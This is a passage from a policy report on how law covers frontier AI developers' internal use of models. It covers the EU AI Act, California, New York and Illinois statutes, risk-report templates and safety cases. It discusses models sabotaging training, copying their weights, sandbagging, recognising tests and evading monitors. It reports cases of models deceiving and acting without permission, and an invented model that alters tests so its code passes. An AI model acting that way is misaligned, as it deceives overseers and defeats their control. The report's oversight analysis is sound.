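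All four routes concern AI systems, whereas frontier developers' main duties concern models. The relevant article mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market, so a developer could argue that it can use a model internally indefinitely without taking on these duties. Pistillo responds by citing Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the articles, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Frontier developers nearly always connect internal models to tools, code and computing infrastructure, which makes the models part of a system. Kwon and Casper accept this argument and expect it to cover most general-purpose models that companies use in their operations.

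The main objection rests on the research exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. He reads this exemption narrowly, because the Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research and EU chemicals law limits a similar exemption to controlled, laboratory-scale work. A model built to study how AI systems deceive people might qualify, but one that helps to develop the next commercial model would not. On his reading, SSI would struggle to claim this exemption because it describes its safe superintelligence as a product.

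A developer that releases nothing could rely on two exclusions in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which seems to override the exemption for internal processes in the cases that matter here. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law, but they cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

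Pistillo's reading is persuasive for a model that does everyday commercial work inside a company in Europe. The reading is weaker for a model that only helps to train its successor, because a developer can plausibly say this use is part of development before market release. Apollo Research itself calls the question open, which is consistent with the earlier caution from Delaney and colleagues. Guidance from the European Commission could reduce the doubt, but only a court could settle the question.

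### A laboratory with no revenue

Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one. It spends $1.5 billion of investors' money a year on research. It sells and releases nothing, but its staff use the model every day to write code and design experiments. It has offices in California, New York and Illinois and a few researchers in Paris. No large company controls it.

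| Law | What applies to the laboratory | What it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident reports, ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, internal-use risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Incident reports, ban on misleading statements | Safety framework, internal-use risk summaries, registration |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Incident reports, ban on misleading statements, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, internal-use risk summaries, registration, annual audit |
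| EU AI Act | On Pistillo's reading, the duties for models with systemic risk | On the narrow reading, all of those duties |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Arguably, supplying code, data and weights on request | The ban on deploying systems that do not comply |

The states also require every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a short report when it deploys a new model. This laboratory never has to publish one because it never deploys a model. It has to contact a state only after a critical safety incident, and even then, only large developers face civil penalties in New York and Illinois. Unless such an incident occurs, the laboratory can lawfully use one of the most powerful models in the world for years in any of the three states without telling any official that the model exists.

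The laboratory's duties depend heavily on its revenue. The state laws count all gross revenue, so if the laboratory earned $600 million from consultancy unrelated to its model, it would owe every duty on large developers the next year. The same would be true if a company with $600 million in sales bought a controlling share in it. If its revenue stayed at zero and it trained a model ten times larger, its duties would not change.

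California has a chance to fix this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Under the statute, it must ensure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers, and a company that spends $1.5 billion a year is well-resourced by any ordinary standard. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Revenue is also hard to verify, since private companies rarely publish their accounts. The legislature would have to make any change to the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

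### What a spending test would change

Anthropic proposed another test in its "Advanced AI Framework" of June 2026 and later shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The example laboratory comfortably meets the spending test. It would have to test its model for serious risks, publish a safety plan, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. It would still not have to produce a system card, because it never deploys the model.

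The spending threshold leaves a gap, because a laboratory that spent $900 million a year and earned nothing could train the same model and stay outside the federal rules. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the override applied even to developers below the draft's thresholds, this laboratory would no longer have to report incidents to California and would have no federal duty either. Congress could prevent this by limiting the override to companies that the federal law covers. The draft is early and private, so its wording on this may change.

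A lower spending threshold would cover more companies, but it would also impose audits and paperwork on firms well behind the frontier. The computing cost of a single run is a more precise measure. Assuming an hour on one chip costs $2, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on the type of chip described below would cost roughly $400 million, well above the $100 million threshold in New York's original act and in the unused Illinois bill.

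### Finding a developer that has not declared itself

Even a well-drafted trigger fails if officials don't know the developer exists. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular. To show that a company is covered, a regulator needs to know how much computation the company used and what it built, but the regulator has no power to demand this information until it has shown that the company is covered.

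**Registration** helps only with companies willing to register. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so a journalist or employee who knows of a missing one can point it out. The filings name the company, its main owners and its contacts, but do not describe its models. Because only large developers must register, the example laboratory could lawfully stay off both lists. Requiring every frontier developer to register when it starts a qualifying run would close that gap and place very little burden on an honest company.

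The United States briefly required something close to this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations. This requirement applied whether or not a company had revenue or planned a release. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reporting quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the rule never took effect. The scheme's most useful feature was that it collected reports from both developers and cluster owners. If an owner reported a huge facility and no developer reported a run there, officials would have had a reason to ask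 questions.

**Cloud-customer records** could provide the same kind of check. Most laboratories rent at least some of their computing power, and the provider knows who pays and roughly how many chips they use. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until 2026, so one supplier could have given a regulator a good idea of the scale of its work. The Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large, potentially dangerous model. To find a domestic laboratory, a state would need similar reports about domestic customers. A developer could still divide its work among several providers or buy its own chips, and a provider cannot always tell training from other heavy use.

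Buying chips leaves evidence too. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations would need about 87,000 of these chips for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 120 megawatts. A laboratory using newer chips would need fewer of them and less power, but its site would still be so large that the electricity company, the chip supplier and probably the local planning office would know about it. Officials could look for unregistered buyers of tens of thousands of chips.

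**Chip and power data** cannot prove that a company has crossed the threshold. A data centre that serves millions of customers looks much like one that trains a single model, and a tenant in a shared building may not appear in the building's electricity records. A slower run also draws less power at any moment. Spread over a year, the same training would need about 24,000 chips and 33 megawatts. The regulator can best use these records to decide which companies to question, and it then needs the authority to demand an answer.

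None of the three state laws explicitly lets an agency demand training records from a company that has not declared itself. New York's department may be able to go furthest without new legislation, because the amended act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. It could try to make every frontier developer report a qualifying training run, but a developer would probably object that the legislature deliberately limited registration to large companies.

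## Writing the report on internal use

The three state laws specify who receives a large developer's internal-use risk report and roughly how often. They leave almost all of the report's contents to the developer, so two groups of researchers published templates in 2026.

### What the law leaves open

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a single sentence sets out California's duty to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing, and the act does not define "reasonable".

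"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer could argue that a model that slowly corrupts the company's safety research doesn't yet meet this definition, although such corruption is one of the main dangers of internal use.

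The developer decides how to assess the risk, how long the summary should be and which figures go into it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures. An earlier version would have made the assessments of internal use public, but legislators dropped this to satisfy opponents. The summaries are now exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

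The office might not share the summaries widely within government either. The act expressly lets it pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but includes no such provision for the summaries. A developer still may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk in a summary, unless it did so in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

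New York's summaries will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers will fund the office through a levy, which California's law lacks. The department could probably use its rule-making power to require a standard template without a new law.

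The EU Code of Practice is more detailed about what the report must contain. A developer that signs it sends the AI Office a Model Report for each covered model. Delaney and colleagues pick out the parts that matter for internal use. Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe the model's past and expected use, including its work on other models. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, and Measure 7.3 a description of all security measures. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that signatories must assess.

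Even so, a developer could answer Measure 7.1 with a paragraph saying that its staff use the model for coding and research. Charnock and colleagues complain that neither California nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use developers should disclose. The AI Office is better placed to ask for more. The European Commission's powers to request information and access to models were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

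### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues wrote their template for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in April 2026, and designed it to meet the reporting requirements of California, New York and the EU with one document. It covers two threats: a model that acts harmfully on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. Either could sabotage the company's research, contribute directly to a catastrophe, or copy the model's weights outside the company.

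For each threat, the developer considers whether the model or person has the means to do serious harm, a motive to do it, and an opportunity to do it undetected. Together, the answers should form a safety case for the internal use. The table gives the main evidence for each.

| | Misbehaviour by the model | Misuse by insiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Scores on hard general tests and AI-research tests; share of real engineering tasks it completes in the company's own code; ability to recognise a test; how much of its reasoning people can read | How much it helps with biological, chemical or cyber weapons compared with public models; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
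| **Motive** | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; signs of deception in its internal workings; odd behaviour in daily use | Background checks; breaches of security rules; number of people flagged as a concern |
| **Opportunity** | Tasks and permissions; monitoring; results of deliberate attempts to defeat the controls | Number of people at each level of access; logging; approvals for sensitive actions; training against phishing and coercion |

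Public tests reveal little about what a model can do inside a particular company, so the template adds measures of the work the model actually does there. A developer might compare the computing power spent on experiments that people designed with the computing power spent on those that models designed. Or it might compare the cost of running research models with the cost of its researchers' salaries. These figures also give governments an early sign that AI research is speeding up.

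Motive is the hardest of the three to measure, because a model may behave well only when its situation looks like a test. Developers can set up a "honeypot", a situation in which the model seems to have an unmonitored chance to act against them. Delaney and colleagues also want reports to include minor odd behaviour, since the aim is to collect warning signs before anyone confirms a serious fault. If another company's model turns out to be badly misaligned, the developer should explain why its own training would not produce the same result.

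The most useful entries on opportunity describe what the model can change without a person's approval. The report should cover any part the model plays in approving training runs, allocating computing power or clearing a model for release. Where one AI system monitors another, the report should also give the share of known bad actions that the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

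The insider column goes to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use a description of vetting and monitoring to avoid them. The rest is better suited to a public summary, with redactions. Delaney and colleagues add that these redactions should take into account that a misbehaving model might read the report too.

They also set rules for the writing. A report should present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, admit uncertainty and explain any missing evidence. In its assessment of GPT-5, for example, METR explained that the model's limited ability to act independently made some sabotage tests unnecessary. Without such an explanation, a regulator can't tell whether evidence was left out deliberately or overlooked. A technical annex should give the prompts, tools and scoring rules for every test so that others can repeat it.

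### Sorting by the kind of information

Charnock and colleagues sort what outsiders need to know into four categories: capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. For each, they ask what might go wrong if the developer disclosed it and how to limit the damage.

Disclosures about **capabilities** include test scores, how internal models relate to public ones, and the share of internal computation that goes to internal models. These facts could reveal a new training run to rivals, who might hurry if they saw a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research. The proposed remedy is to tell regulators first and the public after a short delay, and to publish normalised figures instead of raw totals.

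**Usage** means the tasks a model performs, how long it works without human direction, and how many of its changes to the training process a person checks. Disclosing this could show rivals how the company organises its research, or alarm the public. The company can avoid the first problem by publishing a broad description and giving the details only to trusted outsiders. Charnock and colleagues concede that this can't fully solve the second, since a regulator may dislike what it reads.

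**Safeguards** are the most sensitive category, but developers can publish how they train a model to behave well, because this rarely exposes a weakness. A description of a particular monitoring system can show an attacker how to get past it, so developers can send that information through the secure channels that financial auditors already use.

**Governance** covers prohibited uses, staff policies, access and incident handling. A duty to publish may discourage honest self-examination here too, so Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential third-party reviews. These reduce the embarrassment of bad publicity, but a developer that fears its regulator still has a reason not to look for problems.

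They recognise that the full list is demanding, so they pick four questions to start with. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them? How do the capabilities of its internal and public models differ? Which safeguards apply to the internal models? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

### Where the two templates differ

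A developer using the first template has to argue that its internal use is safe, and a regulator can look for weak steps in the argument. A developer using the second template answers a list of questions. This makes companies easier to compare, but it also lets a developer give accurate facts without drawing a conclusion from them.

They also cover different models. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, so a released model could do much of the company's research and receive little attention. Charnock and colleagues' scheme would still cover that model because it does privileged work. If a company has released nothing, Delaney and colleagues' test covers every internal system, because there is no released model to compare with.

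The second template gives much less space to the insider threat. It includes the approximate number of people with access and their seniority, but not background checks, security breaches or staff flagged as a concern. A regulator worried about theft would need the first template's annex.

The most basic disagreement is over what the risk of internal use should be compared with. Delaney and colleagues ask the developer to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what public AI systems and other tools already create. This standard makes sense for the risk that an employee seeks help with a weapon, because an internal model adds little if a public one is just as helpful. It is less useful for sabotage by the model. A customer's copy has no access to the training process, so almost all of the sabotage risk is additional, and the comparison doesn't help the developer decide how much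 of it to accept. Charnock and colleagues have a related worry, that companies excuse their own weak governance by pointing to rivals with worse governance.

The best report would start with the first template's argument and insider annex, then answer the second template's questions about usage for every model that does privileged work.

### What developers have published

Outsiders cannot read the quarterly summaries, so they have to judge developers by what the developers choose to publish. Anthropic has published the most relevant material, and Delaney and colleagues took many of their indicators from it. They cite its February 2026 risk report, in which the company described how it deliberately trained misaligned models, some openly destructive and some deceptive, to test whether its monitoring would catch them. Anthropic also admitted in the report that its security was not strong enough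 to defend against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic disclosed in its April update on Mythos Preview that it had accidentally trained the model against its written reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model produces before it answers. Such training can teach a model to write acceptable reasoning while it does something else. The company was unsure how much the error had affected the finished model. A regulator needs this sort of detail because it weakens any later claim that staff can detect bad intentions by reading the model's reasoning.

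Charnock and colleagues found other useful details in Anthropic's documents, including a 24-hour period of alignment testing before wide internal use of Mythos Preview and an average fourfold gain in staff productivity. The productivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. For staff surveys, Delaney and colleagues want to know how the company worded the questions and chose the respondents. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports, but readers of the published versions still depend on the company for most of the facts.

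OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's safety framework for California and its public summary for the EU Code. It has little on internal use. OpenAI applies its risk processes to released models and, "in some cases", to internal models for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. California's wording is broader and requires the framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, *including* the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen, for example, would create a catastrophic risk without the model circumventing oversight. The framework's security section covers staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity, but it focuses on protecting the company's assets and barely addresses what an authorised user might do with the model.

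OpenAI also leaves out the quarterly summaries. The law doesn't require it to describe them there, but without a description readers don't learn what the state receives. Other company documents do address some of these topics. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework applies to internal systems that substantially advance the capability frontier, and that the company has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

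### A one-page report

Suppose a large developer has an unreleased model named Tern, which writes code and runs experiments. The developer's report covers July to September 2026, Tern's second quarter of internal use. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Public summary | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Clearly better than our released model at finding software flaws and at long research tasks | Test scores; the flaws it found |
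| Share of internal computation | More than half of the computing power we spend on running models for staff | 60% of chip-hours in September, up from 35% in June, with a breakdown by team |
| Unsupervised work | A typical task runs for 2 hours without human direction; the longest ran for 31 hours | The longest tasks, and what Tern could change during them |
| Review of code changes | People reviewed 74% of Tern's changes to our training code; an AI monitor alone checked the rest | 12,000 changes, 3,120 of them checked only by the monitor; it caught 45 of 50 planted flaws and wrongly flagged 2% of sound changes |
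| Misbehaviour | In four cases Tern altered a test so that its code would pass | Logs, causes and repairs |
| Access | Staff in approved roles | 420 people can use Tern, 25 can use a version without safety filters, 6 can copy the weights |
| Insider controls | An outside firm tested them in August | Vetting rules, breaches, staff flagged, the firm's findings |
| Main doubt | Tern may recognise our tests and behave better during them | The results that raised this doubt |

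The developer concludes that it can keep using Tern for this work but should not yet let it start training runs without approval.

The public figure for computation is vague because rivals could learn from the exact one. The share of changes people reviewed is public because it reveals little sensitive information and readers can learn a good deal from it about human oversight. Charnock and colleagues would share any count of the defects reviewers found only with the regulator, since it might expose gaps in that oversight.

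The annex makes the 74 per cent less reassuring, because it shows that the monitor missed one planted flaw in ten. If Tern had sabotaged ten of the changes that no person saw, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that the monitor missed at least one, assuming its chance of catching each was independent of the others. The test used only fifty planted flaws, so the monitor's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent. The false alarms are manageable, at about five a week, so the developer could make the monitor more sensitive, but a regulator who saw only the public column would have no reason to ask for that.

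### Vague words and figures that don't compare

Tern's developer could have written that it "applies appropriate monitoring to high-risk uses". Any company could sign that sentence, because it is too vague to prove false. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same problem when they scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and many defined their limits with unmeasurable words like "severe".

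Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so their results don't show how companies behave or what they tell regulators in private. But a company that has never set a measurable limit will struggle to report whether it has stayed within one. OpenAI's newer framework partly shares this weakness. OpenAI describes its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, and says it will update its EU report "as appropriate".

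Percentages can also mislead, so a report should give counts too. People reviewed 74 per cent of Tern's changes this quarter, up from 60 per cent in the previous quarter. But the number that went without human review almost doubled, from 1,600 out of 4,000 to 3,120, because Tern made many more changes.

The choice of unit causes a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer measure the share of internal computation in operations, chip-hours or tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Suppose Tern needs three times as many chip-hours per token as the company's other models. If it uses 60 per cent of the chip-hours, it processes a third of the tokens. Two companies with identical usage could therefore report 60 and 33 per cent, and one company could appear to almost halve its reliance on a model by changing the unit.

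"Review" needs a definition too. One company might count a change as reviewed when an engineer clicks to approve it, and another only when an expert has read the code and run it. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask for the review method along with the share of changes reviewed. Delaney and colleagues suggest that regulators, or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, issue common templates. Until they do, a developer should at least keep its definitions fixed from quarter to quarter and restate the old figures whenever it changes one.

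### When the model changes between reports

A report describes a model at one moment, but developers keep training internal models, connecting them to new tools and trying out short-lived variants. By the time a regulator reads about Tern, the staff may be using something different. California's act calls for written updates "as appropriate", which again lets the developer decide when an update is needed.

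Delaney and colleagues give more definite triggers. A developer should update its report early if:

- it starts using a more capable model, or further training substantially improves the model's ability to act independently;
- it uses a version with fewer safeguards, such as a helpful-only model;
- a new training method makes misalignment harder to rule out, for example because the model no longer reasons in human language;
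- anything else increases the means, motive or opportunity for harm, such as wider permissions;
- a serious and unforeseen safety or security incident occurs.

The developer then has 14 days to send an update, which is comprehensive if the change undermines most of the old safety case and shorter if it affects only part. A new tool, a repaired bug or an edited instruction can usually wait for the quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues would have developers report at every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Any new kind of privileged work would also trigger a report under their proposal, even if the developer thinks the old safety case still covers it.

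If the 14-day period had begun when an early version of Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026, a regulator would have had a full account by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Staff could still have used the model for two weeks before the regulator heard of it. A short notice on the first day of use, followed by the full report, would remove most of that delay, and a company that already tests a model before wide internal use would have little trouble writing the notice.

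OpenAI's triggers for its EU report are similar but have no 14-day limit. They include a material change in capabilities, new uses or connections that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The company also decides every six months whether the report needs an update for its most capable models, and it won't consider one necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The framework sets no new date if that release is delayed.

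Suppose that in the fifth week of the next quarter, Tern's developer lets Tern start training runs without approval. Under Delaney and colleagues' rules, this increases Tern's opportunity to do harm, so the developer must submit an update by the end of the seventh week. Under OpenAI's rules, the developer would have to submit one only if it decided that the change materially increased the risk. Under California's act, the state might not hear about the change until the quarter ended.

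All of these triggers depend on the developer noticing the change and admitting that it matters. Charnock and colleagues also expect significant changes to be frequent, which may tempt companies to rush their reports or file them badly. Small changes are even harder to handle, because ten minor improvements can together produce a much riskier model even if none would trigger an update alone. Delaney and colleagues rely on the quarterly report to cover these changes, which works only if the developer compares the current model with the one in its last full safety case. A developer that compares each version with the previous week's may never find a change large enough to report.

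## Arguing that an unreleased model is safe

In a quarterly report, a developer tells a regulator how it uses a model and what has changed since the last report. To show that this use is safe, the developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

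That paper and another from the same year, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, brought the method to frontier AI from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique by safety researchers at the University of York, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and that UK AISI has made them a research programme.

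### From test results to an argument

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 3 of 40 hacking problems. A reader can't tell from this whether the problems resemble real attacks, whether a score of 3 is reassuring, or what the developer would do if the next version solved 20. In a safety case, the developer has to answer those questions. It makes a top claim about the whole system and breaks it into narrower claims that would together make the top claim true. It gives evidence for each narrower claim and explains why the evidence supports it. It also states its assumptions and the doubts that, if justified, would defeat a claim.

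Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft with a safety case used this notation. The bottom level of the tree contains references to data, and every claim above it needs reasoning that connects the claim to the data. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework for leaving out this reasoning and offering only evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low test score supports such a claim only if the test covers the relevant attacks and the testers got the model to perform at its best.

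Tern, the invented model discussed earlier, writes code and runs experiments inside one company. The developer's top claim might be that its staff can use Tern for research from October to December 2026, with Tern's present permissions, without an unacceptable risk that it sabotages its successor's training or copies its own weights out of the company. Three narrower claims support this top claim.

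| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern cannot copy its weights out | Its accounts cannot read the weights; it failed at every attempt in testing | Tern did its best in the tests, and nobody has since widened its permissions | One successful attempt, or signs that Tern held back |
| Reviewers would catch serious sabotage of training code | People review 74% of changes; the AI monitor caught 45 of 50 planted flaws | The planted flaws resemble those Tern would write, and Tern cannot tell which changes a person will read | A harmful change that passed review |
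| Tern does not try to sabotage anything | No sabotage in 3,000 trials that seemed to offer an unwatched chance | Tern behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test | Signs that Tern recognised the trials |

The monitor missed one planted flaw in ten, which is a problem for the claim that reviewers would catch serious sabotage, even though 45 out of 50 would look good in a list of test results. The developer can have people review more of the changes, improve the monitor, or weaken the claim and rely more on the other two claims. It also has to address contrary evidence, since Tern altered a test four times last quarter so that its code would pass. That falls short of sabotage, but a reviewer should expect the developer to explain why a model that cheats on tests would not also cheat on something more important.

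### Three kinds of argument

Tern's developer argues that the model can't cause one kind of harm, that safeguards would stop another, and that the model wouldn't try to cause harm anyway. Most frontier AI safety cases combine these kinds of argument, which go back to work by Clymer and colleagues. According to Feakins and colleagues, UK AISI researchers then built on that work. They wrote a template for arguing that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, and sketched a safety case based on controlling the model.

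The simplest argument to check is that **the model cannot do the harm**, and it suits weak models. If a model fails at the basic steps of an attack even with expert help and good tools, the developer can make a sound case without saying much about its motives. The argument no longer holds once the model succeeds, and by April 2026 Anthropic could no longer make it about hacking by Mythos Preview. It can also fail earlier without anyone noticing, because testers may prompt the model poorly or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the dangers for which the company was still developing tests.

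**Safeguards prevent the harm.** The developer accepts that the model could cause harm without safeguards, and argues that access limits, monitoring and human review would prevent it. The best evidence comes from people or models that try hard to get past the safeguards and fail. This argument works as long as the testers are at least as good as the model at finding weaknesses and the reviewers can still understand its work. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI admits that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures its earlier tests had missed, and that it paused access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that after OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, the company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone. OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor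 as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

**The model can be trusted.** In principle this argument could survive at any level of capability, since a model that does not want to cause harm needs no restraint. In practice it has the weakest evidence. A good illustration of what it requires is the set of claims that Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess at OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

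- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer;
- strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out subversion;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The other claims depend heavily on the last one, because if a model can plan without leaving readable traces, a clean record during internal use may only mean that nobody noticed its misbehaviour. Developers also need new evidence of safety for each version. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

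As models improve, developers have to rely less on the argument that a model is unable to cause harm and more on safeguards, and eventually on the model's trustworthiness. The evidence gets harder to measure at each step. A developer should state in advance which test result would make it give up each argument, because a company that already depends on a model for its research will be tempted to find a new argument whenever the old one fails.

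### How much a clean record proves

Tern's developer relies on 3,000 trials without sabotage. Suppose a model does the harmful thing in a fraction *p* of its tasks. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. For small *p*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

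| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A company whose staff and software give a model ten million tasks a month could run 30,000 flawless trials and still be unable to rule out 1,000 failures a month. To lower that bound to one failure a month, it would need 30 million flawless trials, as many as the model's real tasks in three months. If one trial failed, the bound on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the company would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

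These bounds are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Their importance depends on the failure, since a thousand skipped software tests a month may be a nuisance but one stolen copy of the weights could be a disaster. Testing alone can't support a bound low enough for the worst harms, so the developer needs other layers of protection and can combine the numbers for each layer.

Tern makes 12,000 code changes a quarter. If sabotage takes the form of a code change, the clean record is consistent with up to 12 bad ones. Only the monitor reviews about 25% of all changes, which would include about three of the 12. The monitor misses one in ten, so about 0.3 bad changes a quarter would be expected to get through, assuming that people catch everything they review. If Tern can tell which changes no person will read, it can put all 12 there, and the expected number rises to 1.2. This fourfold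 increase comes from one wrong assumption in the table, without any change in the test results.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. A developer can reach 30,000 trials by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the developer has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem, because the calculation works only if the model behaves in the trials as it does in real work. If it recognises 90 per cent of the 30,000 trials and always behaves well in those, only the other 3,000 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in real work then rises to 1 in 1,000, which allows 10,000 failures a month. If it recognises every trial, a clean record puts no limit on that rate.

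Running more trials would compensate for those the model recognises as tests if the developer knew how often this happened, but it usually doesn't. Staff can count the cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but this gives only a lower limit, because the model may recognise a test without writing this down. The unrecognised trials are also unlikely to be a fair sample, because the scenarios that matter most, dramatic ones with a tempting opportunity for sabotage, are easy to spot as artificial. A small set of realistic trials can be more informative than a much larger set of obvious ones, so a developer would do better to build its trials from real tasks and to measure separately whether the model can distinguish the trials from real tasks.

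### When a case is due

Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about deployment decisions. Their safety cases cover a fixed "deployment window", after which the developer would presumably have to argue its case again. Companies' early plans also emphasized deployment. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required safeguards before deployment for models at its High level of capability, and required them during development only at the higher, Critical level. When a model is developed in secret, the safety case has to be due before deployment.

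The earliest possible date is before training begins. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests what a company could tell the public or trusted partners at that point:

- the expected start and end dates of the run;
- the amount of computation;
- the data, including how much of it is biological sequence data and what the company does to prevent anyone from poisoning it;
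- the expected level of capability, and whether it comes close to a danger threshold;
- how the company will watch for risks during the run.

At this stage there is no model to test, so the safety case has to rest on forecasts. Its main value is that it commits the developer to predictions. If the model turns out far more capable than predicted, reviewers have a reason to stop the training run and ask why.

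### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

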